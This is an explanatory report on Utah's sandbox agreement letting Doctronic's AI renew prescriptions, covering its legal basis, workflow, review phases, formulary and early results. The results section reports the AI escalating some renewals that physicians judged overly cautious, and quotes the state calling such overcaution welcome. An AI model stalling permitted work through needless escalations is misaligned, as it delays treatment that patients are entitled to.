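# Utah's approval of AI prescription renewals and the spread of state AI sandboxes

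## What is a regulatory sandbox, and how does Utah's work?

In October 2025 Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. The agreement lets the company's software renew patients' prescriptions, a decision the law reserves for licensed clinicians. The Utah Department of Commerce announced it on 6 January 2026 in a news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and described it as the first programme of its kind in the country. Utah used a regulatory sandbox, a scheme under which a government relaxes chosen rules for approved participants, for a limited time and under supervision. The legislature had not rewritten the rules on prescribing.

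### Licences, scope of practice and renewals

In the United States, the states, not the federal government, license doctors, nurses, pharmacists and most other professionals. State law describes each profession's work, sets the education and exams required to do it, and gives an agency power to discipline those who do it badly. The acts a licence permits are its holder's scope of practice. Anyone who performs those acts without the right licence commits unlicensed practice, which the state can punish even if no patient is harmed.

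In Utah, the Division of Professional Licensing (the licensing division) enforces these rules, with advice from boards of practitioners, including the Utah Medical Licensing Board (the medical board). Utah has in recent years extended the authority to prescribe to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants to reduce physicians' workload, according to Doctronic's application to the state, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Each of those changes, however, gave the authority to a person with a licence.

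*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives as its first legal concern about the pilot that the software practises medicine without a licence, because it makes clinical judgments and prescribes medication. A program that only suggests renewals for a doctor to approve avoids this problem, because a licensed person still does the prescribing. Doctronic's pilot begins in roughly this way, with physicians checking each decision beforehand, but in later phases the software sends the authorisation to the pharmacy itself. No licensed person then judges the individual case before the patient can collect the drug, so the company could be charged with unlicensed practice. The state may also discipline physicians who lend their names to orders they have not examined. The agreement gives relief from both risks and relaxes parts of Utah's telehealth law, which sets duties for clinicians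 who treat patients remotely.

A renewal differs from a refill. When a physician prescribes a month's tablets with three refills, the pharmacist can dispense three further supplies under the original order without another medical decision. After the last refill, or once the prescription expires, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorisation to continue the same drug. Doctronic's application says that patients commonly ask the pharmacy for a refill without realising that the prescription has expired, and the pharmacist then has to contact the prescriber's office. Software that simply passed on requests for outstanding refills would be of little concern to a licensing agency. Many documents about the pilot, including the application, use the two words interchangeably, but the renewal is the act that needs a licence.

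### From financial products to AI

Financial regulators devised the sandbox. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016 so that firms could test new products on a limited number of real customers under its supervision. The regulator could waive particular rules or issue letters promising not to take enforcement action. Arizona set up the first U.S. state sandbox in 2018, also for financial products.

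The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. A rule that predates a technology may block a useful product without preventing any harm, or it may be the public's main protection against a bad one. Without a trial, nobody has the data to tell which. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives gathering evidence as the main reason for the state's agreements, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), writing to the medical board, called each agreement "a controlled test".

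The remedy for a failed trial carries over less well from finance to medicine. A financial firm can usually repay a customer who loses money, but a patient who should have stopped taking a drug may suffer an injury that no payment can reverse. Utah's officials partly address this by being less willing to allow tests where a wrong answer would cause more serious or less reversible harm, and they have so far kept controlled substances out of every prescribing pilot. This reduces the risk, but it also means the sandbox produces evidence mostly about easier cases.

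### The statute and its amendment

Utah's scheme rests on the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), which Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss sponsored and the governor signed on 13 March 2024. The law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) within the Department of Commerce. It also gave the office a research programme, the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, under which the office chooses topics to study and recommends legislation based on its findings. The state's agreements with companies are part of this programme. Each is a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract stating which rules the state will not enforce against the company and on what conditions.

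The Utah Legislature has since amended the act through House Bill 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), which took effect on 6 May 2026, about six months after Doctronic signed its agreement. The bill moved the provisions on agreements from sections 13-72-302, 303 and 305 of the state code to sections 401, 402 and 403 and repealed section 304, so the section numbers in the Doctronic agreement are out of date. It also changed some of the substance. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) contains the current text.

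Some of the changes loosen the scheme. The 2024 version required the office to work with participants on benchmarks and to make rules on their cybersecurity and use of data. The amendment deleted both duties. It also removed a reference to restitution for users from the definition of regulatory mitigation. But every agreement must now specify what the company must disclose to consumers and report for the office's audits. Future agreements can still contain benchmarks and data protections, as Doctronic's does, but the act leaves those terms largely to negotiation.

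### Who may apply, and what they must show

Anyone who uses AI in Utah, or wants to, may apply, in any field where a state rule stands in the way. The applicant has to satisfy the AI office on five points:

- It has the technical ability to deploy the technology responsibly and to supervise its use.
- It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
- It has an effective plan to monitor and minimise the risks.
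- The scale, scope and length of the test are suitably limited.
- The technology offers "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks".

The standard on benefits is lenient. Because it includes both "potential" and "may", an applicant does not have to show that the benefits will probably exceed the risks. That is perhaps unavoidable in a scheme meant to find out whether they do, but it means that controlling the risks depends mostly on the limits and the monitoring.

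The act lets the office decide what an application must contain. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes eight steps for health products. After an informal conversation, the company submits a proposal of two to ten pages covering its record, the product, the people who would use it, the evidence that it can work and the relief it wants. The company and the office meet to discuss the proposal, and the office brings in the agencies concerned. The company then writes an extended proposal, typically of 20 to 50 pages, covering the product's clinical scope, its technical design, and the plans for introducing it and managing its risks. If this proposal meets the office's expectations, the office sends it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience.

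A second meeting covers the reviewers' findings and may lead to revisions. The company then demonstrates the product or gives officials a test version that they can try to make fail. The test version is preferred if the product deals directly with consumers or uses generative AI. The company also submits its privacy policy, customer agreement and insurance policy. Finally, the parties negotiate and sign the contract.

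The office scores proposals against a rubric, but a poor answer does not disqualify a company. The office generally accepts a concrete commitment to add a safeguard later, and it will consider an explanation of why a safeguard would not work for the product. Once both sides have signed, the office publishes the agreement and the extended proposal without any confidential passages. Outsiders can then check a company's conduct against its promises, though they see those promises only after the state has accepted them.

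### Who decides, and whom they consult

The AI office can grant relief only if the head of the agency that enforces the rule also signs. In health care, that agency is usually the licensing division. The Doctronic agreement names three signatories: Zachary Boyd, director of the AI office; Mark Steinagel, director of the licensing division; and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive.

The act requires the office to consult the relevant agencies on the terms of an agreement. The office may also consult outside experts on whether an applicant qualifies, but this is optional. The act does not mention the professional boards by name, and in a letter of 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards.

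The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it now presents clinical proposals to a working group that the medical board set up in 2026, and that it will also send new proposals to third-party evaluators for clinical and technical vetting. In the State of Utah's slide deck *Healthcare AI*, the office asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. The act does not require a working group or third-party evaluation, so a future director could presumably do without them.

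### What a company can receive, and for how long

An agreement can offer several forms of relief. It may give a company time to correct a violation before any penalty (the office mentions 30 days as an example), cap or reduce fines, exempt an activity from a rule, or shield the company from state enforcement as long as it keeps to negotiated standards. The amendment added the joint interpretation agreement, in which the office and the relevant agency clarify how an existing law applies to a product. This suits a company that needs certainty about a rule rather than an exemption from it. Under any agreement, a company remains subject to every law that the agreement does not expressly waive, modify or clarify.

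An initial term may not exceed 12 months. The act as passed in 2024 allowed one 12-month extension, and the Doctronic agreement follows that version. It runs for 12 months from signature and can be extended once, by up to 12 months, if the company asks at least 30 days before the term ends. The amended act allows two extensions, which raises the longest possible term from two years to three. Boyd has spoken of one to three years, which fits the amended act but not Doctronic's contract. The parties would probably have to amend that contract in writing to reach a third year.

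Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the AI office decides whether to continue the pilot rather than renewing it automatically. Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (1 December 2026) still describes the pilot as running under an agreement, which suggests that the office granted an extension.

The act requires the office to conduct regular audits while an agreement is in force. The office's own procedure adds monthly data reports and a monthly meeting with the company, followed by quarterly reports. The office expects the company to provide a public version with each quarterly report. This version should compare how often human reviewers disagree with the AI with how often they disagree with each other. Clinicians do not always agree, so the rate of disagreement with the AI would be hard to interpret on its own. By the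 end of the eleventh month, the company submits an annual report, in which it may request an extension or propose a change in the law.

### How relief ends, and what the legislature hears

The office may terminate an agreement at any time and for any reason. Under the act, taking part gives a company no expectation of a property right or licence, which makes it harder for the company to argue in court that the state has taken something from it. A company that breaks the law or the terms of its agreement can lose its place immediately and face the ordinary civil and criminal penalties.

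The Doctronic agreement also covers less drastic cases, in which the company fails to meet an obligation. The office may then ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can pursue its normal remedies. Doctronic may also withdraw at any time. However the agreement ends, the relief stops and the old rule applies again.

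The office reports to the legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee before 30 November each year. The report covers the topics the office proposes to study, the programme's findings and outcomes, the agreements the office has signed, and any legislation it recommends. The 2026 amendment added the item on agreements. Before that, the act did not expressly require the office to tell the committee which companies had been granted relief, although a report on "participation" would normally have covered them.

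The programme itself is temporary. The Utah Legislature's data for House Bill 320 list an end date of 1 July 2027 for the new sections, which apparently lapse then unless lawmakers renew them.

### Changing a law and promising not to enforce it

A regulatory mitigation agreement is much narrower than a change to licensing law, which applies to everyone and lasts until another vote undoes it. Utah made such a change in 2025 with House Bill 452, which set standards for all mental health chatbots in the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot rewrite a rule, and the ban on unlicensed practice has not changed since Doctronic applied. In the central clause of the office's contract with Doctronic, the licensing division promises that it "will forgo any enforcement action" against the company for unlawful conduct, but only for AI renewals of the kind the contract describes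 and only while the company keeps to its terms. Another company that did the same thing without an agreement could be prosecuted.

The promise also binds only the licensing division. The contract expressly preserves the legal remedies of anyone the AI harms, other members of the public, and every other part of the state government. The sandbox therefore does not limit an injured patient's right to sue Doctronic.

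Accounts of the pilot differ on whether it makes the software's conduct lawful or merely leaves it unpunished. The state's news release described an AI system that could "legally participate" in medical decisions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that Utah's officials had waived those requirements. On state law, the contract supports both readings. One clause says Doctronic "may" authorise renewals, which sounds like permission, but the next treats the same activity as unlawful conduct that the division will overlook.

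The amendment changed the definition of a regulatory mitigation agreement, which now begins with an agreement that "permits a participant to use or deploy" AI despite a law that might impede it. The 2024 definition lacked this wording and listed restitution, time to correct violations, reduced fines and "other terms tailored to identified issues". An agreement to set aside the ban on unlicensed practice altogether had to fit under the last of these. But the 2024 act also referred to requirements that an agreement had "expressly waived or modified", so lawmakers evidently expected some waivers. Doctronic's relief therefore had a basis in the act from the start, though a less explicit one than a company signing today would have.

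When nobody knows how well a technology works, a promise of this kind has advantages over a new law. The state can withdraw it in a day, it covers one company and one task, and it comes with reporting duties that a general change in the law might not impose. But it also lets a handful of officials suspend a protection that the legislature enacted. The act requires no public notice or hearing first, and the committee may learn of the suspension only from the next annual report.

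Utah may soon settle some of these questions through ordinary legislation. On 24 November 2026, the AI office, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, published draft legislation on clinical AI for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would require a regulatory mitigation agreement for any system that acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, and would bar these agreements from waiving malpractice liability.

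## What may Doctronic's AI do, and how does it renew a prescription?

Most of the substance of the Doctronic agreement is in its three schedules. Schedule A lists the relief from state rules. Schedule B reproduces the company's application. The contract requires Doctronic to follow the methods and safety protocols in that application, so passages that read like a sales pitch became binding terms. Schedule C is the formulary, the list of drugs the AI may renew.

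### What Schedule A permits

Under the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic's software may authorise a Utah pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or otherwise alter a treatment plan. The agreement's regulatory relief does not cover the company's other services, such as its free health chatbot or $39 video visits with physicians.

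Besides the promise not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice, Schedule A generally requires the software to meet the duties of a telehealth provider, with some allowances. Following the workflow in Schedule B counts as properly documenting the patient's history and symptoms, and following the escalation protocols counts as meeting the duty on referrals. The agreement also excuses the software from the duty to create medical records and make them available to each patient. Doctronic has separately promised to log every decision point, so officials should be able to reconstruct how the software reached a decision, but the telehealth law gives patients no matching right.

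The schedule also protects clinicians. Each order carries a clinician's name, and the licensing division agreed not to enforce the rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against someone whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. The listed provisions cover physicians, physician assistants, nurses and psychologists. The protection does not cover a clinician who deals directly with the patient or with another health care provider, so a physician who takes over an escalated case and speaks to the patient works under the ordinary rules.

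In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Schedule A. The standards remain in the law, but the division has promised not to enforce them against a clinician for allowing their name to be used on the AI's order.

### A renewal, step by step

Ellen, an invented patient, is 62 and takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure. She has used her last refill, and her clinic cannot see her for several weeks. Many people in Utah could be in her position. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

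Ellen creates a free account on Doctronic's website and asks for a renewal. Before continuing, the software must give her the company's name and contact details and tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share her data, and how to complain to the AI office. She has to acknowledge this notice. She also consents to take part in the pilot, and she can ask for a physician at any later point.

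An outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me, then verifies her identity to a federal standard called IAL2. The check is meant to stop one person from opening several accounts to collect the same drug more than once.

Next, Ellen uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, dose and instructions and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If it cannot read the label or match the name, the process stops and Ellen gets an email address for technical support. Under Schedule B, these cases do not automatically go to a physician.

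If the label passes, the software queries Surescripts, a national network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have dispensed. If Ellen's doctor raised her dose to 40 mg in the spring but she photographed an old bottle, Surescripts should show the newer prescription. The software must then escalate the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

If the records agree, the AI takes a medical history in eight parts. Schedule B sets the topics but not the questions, so the last column below shows what the questions might cover for a patient like Ellen.

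| Part of the history | What the AI must establish | For a patient on lisinopril |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | Exact drug, dose, frequency and route | 20 mg by mouth, once a day |
| Indication | The condition the drug is for | High blood pressure or heart failure |
| Efficacy | Whether the drug still works | Recent blood pressure readings |
| Safety | New side effects or a changed response | A dry cough, or swelling of the face |
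| Interactions | All other drugs and supplements | Ibuprofen or potassium supplements |
| Clinical status | New medical events, changes in chronic conditions, and whether the patient has had suitable blood tests | Kidney disease, and the last kidney test |
| Allergies | Current allergies and new sensitivities | A reaction to a related drug |
| Symptoms | Symptoms tied to the drug or the condition | Dizziness on standing |

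Much of this information comes from Ellen herself. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), a full medical record may contain laboratory results, blood pressure trends and notes from recent visits, none of which Surescripts reliably provides. It may also show that a doctor stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active in the dispensing data. If a hospital had taken Ellen off lisinopril and she had misunderstood, the Surescripts database might not reveal the mistake.

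The office also pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little more review, since a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with only a limited look at each patient's recent tests. But it conceded that long-term records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers, and recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them.

After the questions, the AI applies clinical guidelines. If it finds the renewal appropriate, the order goes to the pharmacy Ellen has chosen, although in the pilot's first phase a physician must approve it beforehand. The AI must escalate a case if it falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information, suggests that the drug may be causing complications, or is complex enough to exceed "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement does not define. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that Doctronic can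 send patients whom the AI does not clear to a free video visit with a physician.

According to the same report, a renewal cost $4, which Doctronic said covered verifying identity and retrieving medical records. But in Schedule B, the company promises that users will pay nothing to have their identity or prescription verified. A fee for the renewal itself would not break that promise, but a fee that the company says covers identity checks is harder to defend.

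The pharmacist who receives Ellen's order can see that it came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The new prescription carries the Doctronic physician's name (Drug Topics, 2026). Ellen's own doctor may not know about the renewal (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

Ellen can renew only a limited number of times before she must see a clinician licensed in Utah, in person or remotely. Schedule B ties the limit for each drug to the accepted standard of care and gives no specific number.

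Doctronic also uses a large language model to review all patient interactions for quality and safety, and runs other automated checks for dangerous interactions and signs that a patient is getting worse. This provides some oversight of cases that no physician reads. But the system is the company's own, and the application gives no figures for how many errors it catches.

### Three phases of physician review

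The company's application drew on a study of 500 urgent-care encounters, which compared the AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of clinicians. Doctronic's founders were among its authors, and it did not test renewals. The pilot therefore starts with close supervision and loosens it in three phases:

- **Phase one** covers the first 250 patients. Licensed physicians review every decision before a renewal goes to the pharmacy.
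- **Phase two** covers the next 1,000 patients. The AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- **Phase three** has no set end. Physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases each quarter. Once a year, there is a wider review of the system's performance and clinical outcomes.

In phases one and two, the reviewers judge whether each decision was clinically appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, and how well it screened for interactions, assessed symptoms, and reasoned about them. Retrospective review protects the individual patient less than advance approval does, because although it can reveal a fault and prompt a call to the patient, the patient may already have taken the drug. Schedule B sets no deadline for these reviews. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response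 to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter signed by the heads of the licensing division and the AI office, says they take place "soon after" the prescription is issued.

Schedule B also lists what the company must measure. Phase one covers the AI's approval rate, its agreement rate with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy's system. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes.

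The signed agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures, although the AI office has said that clinical tools ordinarily have to meet a numeric agreement rate before supervision is relaxed. The office must approve the move to phase two, so that decision depends heavily on its judgment.

The software may also change between phases. Schedule B provides for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes to train the AI. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some of its escalations too cautious. Such changes might improve the service, but the agreement does not require physicians to restart the count after an update, so the version that acts alone could differ from the one they checked.

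### Conflicting reports about the phases

Published accounts differ on whether physicians must check 250 cases in total or 250 for each drug class. The signed agreement sets a single threshold of 250 patients. Medical Economics and the law firm Dinsmore described 250 renewals per drug class, while Drug Topics reported 250 requests without dividing them by class.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since explained that it changed the rule. The pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions within that group. The office doesn't say when it amended the agreement, so the per-class figure in Medical Economics' January report may have described either an early change or the company's plans.

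The new rule is much stricter. The office has not defined the groups in its explanation, but if they match the nine classes in the signed formulary, physicians would have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the drugs could leave phase one. The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas Schedule B counts patients, so a patient who renews three drugs would count three times under the new rule but once under Schedule B. Common blood pressure drugs could reach phase two long before drugs that few people request.

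Reports also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* described it as a check on 10% of cases, as did the outlet's later article. Dinsmore likewise described sampling of about 10% as the step after the first 250 renewals. But the contract requires review of every decision in phase two, and the state's letter of April 2026 places random sampling in phase three. The office lists no change to phase two reviews among its amendments. If each of the 1,000 patients renewed one drug, a 10% sample would leave about 900 decisions without physician review.

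### Which drugs are on the list

The AI may renew only what is on the formulary that the parties signed. The formulary has 192 entries, some of which combine several drugs.

| Class in the signed formulary | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 | Albuterol, ibuprofen, prednisone |
| Cardiovascular | 42 | Lisinopril, atorvastatin, furosemide |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | Omeprazole, ondansetron, folic acid |
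| Mental and brain health | 21 | Sertraline, donepezil, rizatriptan |
| Women's health | 15 | Oral contraceptives, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | Metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eye | 8 | Latanoprost, timolol |
| Men's health | 7 | Finasteride, sildenafil |
| Blood thinners | 5 | Apixaban, clopidogrel |

The contract rules out controlled substances. According to the office's memorandum, the formulary also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Before the launch, several physicians and pharmacists licensed in Utah reviewed the company's proposed list and recommended removing some other drugs as too risky, and the office and the company removed them.

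The exclusion for laboratory monitoring does not cover every drug for which lab tests are relevant. The list leaves out warfarin and lithium, which need frequent blood tests, but includes metformin, several statins and levothyroxine. The same memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and it cites thyroid tests as a further advantage of having a full record. The AI can ask whether a patient has had such tests, but its basic workflow does not give it the results.

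The total is also a poor measure of how much prescribing the pilot could take over. Many entries, including vitamin C, melatonin, ibuprofen and loratadine, are available without a prescription. The list also includes short-term treatments, such as benzonatate for coughs and a combination product for colds, although the office describes the formulary as made up of maintenance medications.

Schedule C lists each drug's name, its class and one or two conditions it treats, but generally not its strength or form, so it can be unclear which strengths or forms the AI may renew. For example, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, Doctronic's public version of the list, gives Depo-Provera as a brand name for medroxyprogesterone. Depo-Provera is an injection, and the same page excludes injectables. Doctronic presumably means to renew only the tablets.

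Accounts of the formulary's size vary slightly because the list has changed. Doctronic's public list has 190 entries and omits two that were on the signed list, a lidocaine patch and a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate. Fierce Healthcare reported 191. The AI office has since confirmed that butalbital was removed. It has also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, but Doctronic's public list still includes that drug.

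### What Doctronic must report

Each month, the company must tell the AI office how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. Separate figures are useful because a wrong acceptance may leave a patient on a harmful drug, while a wrong denial may interrupt treatment. The reports must also include user complaints, trends the company's physicians have noticed, and randomly selected excerpts from successful and unsuccessful cases, with personal details removed.

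Doctronic must report any adverse health outcome it learns of, but the contract sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident. The company may never learn of some outcomes, such as when a patient reacts badly to a renewed drug and goes to an emergency department without telling it. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, Doctronic must give the office a final report covering any complaints, lawsuits and harm to users. It has also promised to share its benchmarking results with the medical board.

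The scope of the monthly reports has changed during the pilot. In a January news release, the Utah Department of Commerce said the pilot was tracking timeliness, adherence, patient access and satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described an agreement with the company to start with core safety measures and postpone economic and public health outcomes. This order is sensible for a medical trial, but evidence on the promised benefits will arrive late in a short pilot.

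The contract also bars the company from selling users' information or using it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after removing anything that identifies them. The company needs the office's written approval to mention the agreement in promotional material.

### How the relief can stop

Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time. There is no winding-down period, so Doctronic loses its protection as soon as it receives notice. The agreement has no arrangements for patients partway through a renewal request.

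A change in the law can also end the relief. If new legislation affects whether any part of the agreement is enforceable, the office may require the parties to amend it. If they cannot agree on new terms, the agreement ends as of the day the new law took effect. Because that day could come before the negotiations fail, Doctronic could lose protection for renewals it had already issued.

### Is the agreement still in force?

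Zachary Boyd and Matt Pavelle signed the agreement on 23 October 2025, and the last signature is dated 24 October. The first 12-month term therefore ended in late October 2026. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reported that the programme did not go live until December, so patients could use the service for only part of that term. Doctronic had to request an extension by about 24 September 2026 to stay in the pilot.

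Doctronic probably received an extension, although the AI office does not report one in its published answers. Without an extension, Doctronic would have lost its protection in October, and any further prescription renewals by its AI would have exposed the company to enforcement for unlicensed practice.

The terms of an extension are also unclear. The original contract allows one until late October 2027 at the latest. The law that supports it appears to end on 1 July 2027, so a full extension would outlast the law unless lawmakers renew it before then. The office may have negotiated a shorter extension, or it may be counting on the legislature to renew the law.

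No dated account confirms that the pilot has moved past phase one. State officials said it was in that phase in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare reported the same in an article that described the partnership as seven months old and covered results published in May. Pavelle told the outlet that the AI was doing all the work but that there were still "doctors in the loop". The office could have since approved one or more groups of drugs for phase two, but it mentions no such approval in its account of the amended rule.

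In every phase of the pilot that the state or Doctronic has publicly confirmed, a physician has had to approve each renewal before the pharmacy received it. However, Doctronic's formulary page advertises an AI with authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which the agreement allows from phase two onwards.

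## What do the pilot's results show?

The results so far suggest that Doctronic's AI usually makes the same decision as a physician who has the same information, and that it is more often too cautious than too lenient. They do not show how often patients would be harmed if the AI worked alone, because a physician must approve every renewal in phase one.

### The May 2026 figures

In May 2026 the AI office released a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. It referred the other 28% to a physician for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews.

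When the AI recommended a renewal, the first physician to look at the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a confirmatory lab result, and a second physician then read the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Of the cases the AI escalated, physicians judged 69% to be appropriate escalations and 31% overly cautious. For 100 requests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

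| Requests | The AI's decision | The physicians' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Renew | The first physician agreed |
| 4 | Renew | The first physician wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI |
| 2 | Renew | Neither physician agreed |
| 19 | Escalate | Appropriate |
| 9 | Escalate | Overly cautious |

Fierce Healthcare warned that the sample was small. Neither its article nor TechTarget's gives the number of requests, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. If the data sheet covered 250 requests, for instance, the margin would be about four percentage points for the 91% figure and about 11 for the 31% figure.

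### What the agreement rates measure

Doctronic has publicly described its results as 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). That figure is generous because it excludes escalated cases and counts a renewal as agreement if either of two physicians approved it. Across all 100 requests in the table, the first physician agreed with the AI on about 85.

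The review procedure also favours the AI. The second physician saw a recommended renewal only if the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. For a rough correction, suppose second physicians had read every recommended renewal and approved 91% of them, as the first physicians did. Since at least one physician approved 97%, both would have approved 91 + 91 − 97 = 85%. Both would have withheld approval from 3%, so the two physicians would have agreed in 88% of cases.

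That is close to the 91% rate at which a single physician agreed with the AI. It fits what the AI office told the medical board in the State of Utah slides, that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as with each other. The calculation assumes that the second physicians were as strict as the first, which may be wrong.

Even so, matching the physicians' rate of disagreement is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Physicians differ in their habits, so their mistakes fall on different patients, while software that mishandles a particular drug in patients with kidney disease will probably repeat the mistake for every such patient who takes it.

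A high agreement rate is also fairly easy to reach when most requests deserve approval. If the physicians who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the drug, a program that approved everything would have matched the first physician in roughly three-quarters of cases. The AI matched that physician in 85%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On these figures it is about 0.6, which is respectable but less impressive than 97%.

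The larger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, both the AI and the reviewer could approve the renewal without knowing about it, and the case would count as a success. The first physician hesitated in 9% of cases, citing missing information. The pilot's main weakness may therefore be the AI's ability to gather information about patients, more than its reasoning, and agreement rates are a poor test of that ability.

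### How serious were the disagreements?

Physicians may disagree over something trivial, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also wanted to know how much each disputed case could have mattered. Doctronic analysed the cases using a published scale for rating medical risk. About three months into the pilot, the office had received two monthly reports, and every case in them was rated "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". By then, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office.

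These ratings are useful, but they came from the company with the most to gain from low ones. The office did not name the scale in its update. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division did not name it either when they described it to the medical board in April as "an established academic scoring procedure". Outsiders therefore cannot easily repeat the ratings.

Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that outside researchers found security flaws in Doctronic's public chatbot, and that the flaws persisted after they alerted the company. The AI office responded that the pilot's own safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and block the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

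The office seems to be in no hurry to reduce the overly cautious escalations. "For a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome," it wrote in the data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget. Doctronic's founders are keener to reduce them. Of the 28 escalations in every 100 requests, the company would like the AI to approve the nine unnecessary ones, but a looser threshold could also let through some of the 19 that a physician needed to see. No one can predict how many from the May figures, so the company would need new reviews each time it loosened the threshold.

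### Later figures and the independent review

Figures for a longer period came out in October 2026. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January through September, according to Nonalgorithmic.

That is at most 26% of requests, far below the 72% in the May data sheet. The 72% probably counts only requests that reached a clinical decision by the AI, which would leave out anyone who asked for a drug that is not on the formulary, failed the identity check or gave up partway. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it decided, 600 completed renewals would correspond to about 830 decisions, and about 1,500 requests would have dropped out earlier. The AI may instead have become much more cautious after May.

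Each group of drugs needs 250 prescriptions to leave phase one. If only renewals that the AI completed count, the total is enough for at most two groups to have reached 250 by the end of September.

The October figures include 13 renewals that reviewers flagged over safety concerns and in which both physicians disagreed with the AI. Nonalgorithmic does not say how many renewals the physicians had reviewed. If they reviewed the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, the 13 would be a little over 2%, close to the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician supported in May. These cases deserve more attention than the agreement rate because two physicians would have stopped an order that the AI, working alone, would have sent to the pharmacy. But many of these patients might have come to no harm if the orders had gone through.

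All of these figures come from Doctronic. The office had begun an independent evaluation by the time Fierce Healthcare covered the May results, and its slides for the medical board list "third-party validation of reported data" among its improvements to the pilot. Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) that the state launched further clinical pilots, with outside evaluators, on 5 October. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic wrote that the state was "only now" reviewing Doctronic's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

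Clinicians outside Doctronic can test whether the company's physicians were too lenient. But if they only reread the same conversations, they will be missing the same information. To find renewals that went wrong for reasons nobody could see at the time, evaluators would have to follow patients afterwards, for example by checking hospital visits and test results.

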